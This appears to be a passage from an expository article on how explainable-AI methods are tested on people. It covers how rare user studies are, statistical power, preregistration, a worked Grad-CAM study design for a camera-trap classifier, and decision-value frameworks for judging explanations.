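A more convincing comparison would check whether language models make the same mistakes as people. Researchers could show the models the SHAP plots that Kaur and colleagues' participants misread, or Baer and colleagues' shifted heatmaps, and compare each answer with the human ones. If a model correctly interprets an explanation that most people misread, a developer who relies on the model will approve an explanation that misleads its readers.

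## How reliable are the user studies, and what makes one sound?

Researchers can check a language model's reading of an explanation only against results from people. These results are scarce, and many come from studies that were too small or left out an important comparison.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had a term suggesting human evaluation, such as "user interview", in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128 of them, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

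The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because that figure is right only if none of the roughly 18,000 papers the team didn't read tested anyone. The team searched for "human" or "user" shortly before a word like "test", "evaluation" or "feedback", but "study" wasn't on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 60 participants". Alqaraawi and colleagues call their experiment a user study, and their abstract matches the search only because it also contains "user evaluation".

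Other counts are higher. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found user studies in 11%. An earlier review of 300 conference papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, put the share at one in five.

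The 11% is also approximate. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and the researchers checked only 25 of its answers by hand. They agreed with 88% of those, but 25 checks is barely one per question, so we can't infer much about how well the model recognised user studies.

These counts differ mainly because they cover different papers. Some of the 18,254 papers use explanations to make scientific discoveries, and Suh and colleagues accept that such papers may not need a user study. But even by the highest count, about four in five papers have no user study.

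Many of the existing user studies are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't give the number of participants. Many just asked people whether something was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse one, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or control explanations. In most, the participants and tasks also bore little resemblance to real users and applications.

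The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) adds that many papers leave out participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI, or don't specify what they measured. If two such studies disagree about SHAP, for example, readers can't tell whether the difference came from the participants, the task or chance.

### What can a small study detect?

A study's power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Power matters when interpreting the relevance-map experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, which compared two groups of 32 people. Those with maps did 5.6 points better (p = 0.045).

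Together, these figures imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how much it would vary from one repeat of the study to the next, is then

$$11 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{32}+\frac{1}{32}} = 2.75$$

To be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.4 points. For 80% of repeats to exceed that, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

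$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 2.75 \approx 7.7 \text{ points}$$

The observed difference was smaller than this. If the true benefit of the maps is 5.6 points, an exact repeat of the study would have about a 53% chance of finding a significant result. If the true benefit is 3 points, the chance falls to about 19%, and any repeat that reached significance would overstate the benefit by at least 80%.

The finding may still be right, but the calculation shows that we know very little about the size of the benefit, which could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 11 points. For 80% power, the study would have needed about 61 people per group to detect a difference of 5.6 points, and about 211 to detect one of 3 points.

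Selective publication makes the problem worse. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) notes that computer science often discourages papers on large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers don't present anything new. If small studies mostly get published when they find a benefit, the average published benefit will be too large.

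Asking each participant more questions increases a study's power, as does recruiting more participants. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, participants answered 14 questions and got 58% right on average. Someone with a 58% chance of answering each question correctly would get scores with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points through luck alone, so most of the variation in participants' scores could be luck. Using more photographs would have reduced the variation due to luck and made the result less dependent on the particular 14 that everyone saw, but the researchers wanted to keep the study under 40 minutes so that people wouldn't get tired.

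Xuan and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance. To have 80% power to detect a "medium" effect, they needed about 53 people in each of six conditions, or 318 in total, and they recruited 320. This is much better than choosing a number for convenience, but "medium" is a statistical convention. When comparing two groups, it means a difference of half a standard deviation, which would be 5.5 points in the relevance-map experiment. Whether a 5.5-point improvement would be useful depends on what people want to do with the maps.

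### A sound study from start to finish

Suppose a conservation group has a classifier that labels photographs from automatic cameras as "deer" or "wild boar". It was trained on photographs from one forest, and the group wants to use it in another. Before it does, volunteers will pick out the photographs from the second forest that the classifier is likely to get wrong, so that a person can label them instead. The group wants to know whether Grad-CAM maps help volunteers predict these mistakes.

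This intended use determines who should take part. Machine learning students may be easier to recruit, but they know more about classifiers than the volunteers and perhaps less about boar. The researchers should report what participants know about both. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) proposes years of experience and certifications as measures of expertise, but warns that they may not reflect what people know. A short identification test would measure this knowledge more directly.

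The researchers also need to know, independently of the maps, what the classifier relies on. They could plant a signal, as Adebayo and colleagues did. For example, they could train the classifier on photographs in which most of the boar, but few of the deer, stand beside a feeding station, then check that adding or removing a station changes its predictions.

Participants first study 20 photographs from the first forest with the classifier's answers. The researchers assign them at random to three groups:

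| Group | Shown with each practice photograph |
|---|---|
| No map | The classifier's answer |
| Control map | The answer and a heatmap of whatever is eye-catching, made without the classifier |
| Grad-CAM | The answer and the classifier's Grad-CAM map |

Researchers use the control maps to check whether just any heatmap would help. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation only with no explanation is too easy a test, because most explanations that aren't obviously false will increase satisfaction.

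Comparing Grad-CAM only with control maps wouldn't be enough either. Control maps that mark the eye-catching parts of an image would often mark the animal and could draw attention away from the feeding station. People might then do better with Grad-CAM only because the control maps made the others do worse. Comparing both groups with the group without maps would show whether this had happened.

Everyone then predicts the classifier's answers for the same 40 photographs from the second forest. The researchers hide the answers and the maps to prevent leakage. This also matches the intended use, because the classifier hasn't yet run in the second forest. The species names stay visible, as they would be for the volunteers.

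The researchers choose 20 photographs that the classifier gets right and 20 that it gets wrong, so that people score only 50% if they always name the true animal or always predict a mistake. They should also report the scores for each half separately and weight them by the classifier's real error rate.

Participants earn a small bonus for each correct prediction. Alqaraawi and colleagues paid £0.50 per correct answer on top of £8. Without a bonus, people might barely look at the maps, and a disappointing result could reflect a lack of effort. But a bonus may make people try harder than unpaid volunteers would, so the study could overestimate how much the maps help in everyday use.

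After participants make their predictions, but before they see their scores, the researchers ask them, "How do you think the classifier tells deer from boar?" Asking earlier might prompt people to look for a rule they would otherwise have missed. Two coders record whether each answer mentions feeding stations, without knowing which group the person was in. This can identify someone who predicted well but believes the classifier responds to fur colour. Participants also rate their understanding before seeing their scores, so that the researchers can see who is confident but wrong.

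Before collecting any data, the researchers preregister the study by publishing their main outcome, group sizes, exclusion rules and planned analysis. With three groups and several outcomes, some comparison could easily be significant by chance, and researchers could convince themselves afterwards that they had expected it. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends preregistration for AI research because it lets reviewers distinguish predictions from explanations invented after the fact. AI conferences and journals don't currently require it. Researchers in other fields report that it can cause stress and lengthen projects, but they generally recommend it. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses, as long as the paper labels them.

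The plan should also include an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that the researchers would still treat as practically no difference. Suppose the conservation group wouldn't bother with maps that improved accuracy by less than 5 points, or two extra correct predictions in 40. The researchers can then interpret the difference between Grad-CAM and the control maps like this:

| 95% interval for Grad-CAM's gain | Conclusion |
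|---|---|
| 6 to 13 points | The maps help enough to be worth using |
| 1 to 8 points | The maps help, but perhaps not enough |
| −4 to 3 points | Any gain is too small to matter |
| −4 to 10 points | The study was too small to tell |

Without a margin, a paper might report both of the last two results as "no significant difference", but only the first of them is evidence that the maps don't help.

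The margin also determines the group size. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the maps truly make no difference, the usual equivalence test has 80% power with

$$n = \frac{2 \times 15^2 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2}{5^2} \approx 155$$

people per group, or 465 in total. Groups of this size would also have about an 83% chance of detecting a real gain of 5 points.

The standard deviation of 15 is a guess that a pilot study should replace. The measured value was about 11 in the relevance-map experiment, but almost 24 among people who saw accurate heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' study. At 24 points, each group would need nearly 400 people. Few conservation groups have that many volunteers, so the researchers might have to accept a wider margin.

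The analysis should treat the photographs as a sample too, since another 40 might give a different result. Even then, a positive result would apply only to faults like this one, which a heatmap can mark and a volunteer can name. If the classifier relied on the blue tint of photographs taken at dusk, the maps might not help.

### Should researchers fix the foundations first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues think better experiments won't be enough unless researchers decide what an explanation is supposed to achieve. Of the 617 papers they analysed, 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined any goal of explanation. Many more papers (56%) claimed to test fidelity than ran user studies.

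Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. Fifteen respondents said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and only four had run a user study. Yet about three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The team cautions that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

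They want researchers to give priority to definitions and evaluation, but don't call for a halt to new methods. Their checklist covers whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests fidelity, describes a real use, and evaluates the method with people using it for that purpose.

One objection is that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of why it worked, so explanation methods might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became measurably more accurate, whereas explanation research has no such signal. This is a good reply, although explanation research does have some measurements. For example, Grad-CAM clearly helped people predict the husky classifier but didn't help with foxes, so researchers can't conclude from either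 result that the method is better in general.

In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal blog post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes the field will eventually agree on a shared challenge, as computer vision did with ImageNet. The paper itself argues against a single universal benchmark for tests on people, because users and tasks differ too much. That caution seems right, because a challenge built around snowy backgrounds would reward methods that might be useless for telling similar foxes apart.

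### Should explanations improve a decision?

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. This result is hard to interpret because the explanations may have been poor or the tasks may have left little room for improvement.

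Their method separates these possibilities by calculating what an ideal decision maker could achieve. The researcher first specifies the possible actions, the unknown facts that determine which action is best, and the value of each outcome. The most that anyone could gain by using the information about individual cases is

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_X$ is the average result of an ideal decision maker who uses all the information $X$ about each case, and $R_\varnothing$ is the average result of the best single action applied to every case.

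Suppose the toy lender's officers make the final decision on each loan. A repaid loan is worth 1, a default costs 4 and a refusal is worth 0. In the records, 80% of applicants are in a safer group, where 95% repay, and the other 20% are in a riskier group, where 70% repay. A loan is worth 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 on average in the safer group and 0.70 − 4 × 0.30 = −0.50 in the riskier group, so an ideal officer would refuse everyone in the riskier group. Suppose real officers refuse 50% of that group without a SHAP chart and 70% with one.

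| Who decides | Average value per application |
|---|---|
| Someone who grants every loan | 0.50 |
| Officers without the chart | 0.55 |
| Officers with the chart | 0.57 |
| An ideal officer | 0.60 |

Guo and colleagues would calculate three values from this table. The theoretic value is the most that using the records could add, 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The human-complementary value is the part of this that officers don't already achieve, 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. The behavioural value is the gain from the chart in an experiment, 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02. The chart therefore provides 40% of the available improvement, although a gain of 0.02 would look negligible without the other two values.

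Researchers can calculate the first two values before running an experiment with explanations, and drop a task that leaves too little to gain. Guo and colleagues calculated the first value for a doctor deciding on a biopsy, using real chest X-rays and patient records. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the result of the best fixed decision, which they took as a sign that explanations could help. The ideal doctor learned more about the disease from similar patients than from LIME or SHAP, but this ranking may not hold for real doctors.

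Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation is worthless to an ideal decision maker who already has the records and the model's prediction, because software computes the explanation from both. Real people can still benefit because they don't extract everything from the records themselves. Every explanation method of this kind therefore depends on an assumption about what people fail to notice or work out, and Guo and colleagues want researchers to state that assumption.

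They also criticize studies that only test whether people can predict a model's output. The study of deer and boar partly avoids this criticism, because the volunteers' predictions determine which photographs a person will label. A stricter version would count how many wrong labels the volunteers prevented per hour of work.

A score can't capture every purpose of an explanation, however. In reply to Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a reader imagined an AI that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. Their expected regret would be higher, but they would have learned something they cared about. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision wrongly. An applicant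 who wants to know whether a refusal was fair may be another such case, since she might have no further decision to make.

### Can functional metrics save some of the work?

User studies take a lot of time. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023) describes the difficulty of running them and calls for more efficient ways to evaluate explanations. One way would be to screen methods with functional metrics and test only the most promising ones on people, though Pičulin and colleagues think the field already relies too heavily on such metrics.

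Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that researchers treat a metric's usefulness as a hypothesis. Researchers would first show that people do better on a particular task when given explanations that score better on the metric, and only then use the metric to select methods for that task. This would reduce the number of user studies without replacing them.

Screening methods with an automatic metric before a user study would be sensible, but it can reject the wrong ones. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, people estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, but a developer who kept only the method with the best deletion score would have chosen guided backpropagation. The developer would never have discovered the mistake, because Grad-CAM would not have been tested on people. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to include some of the rejected methods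 in their user studies.
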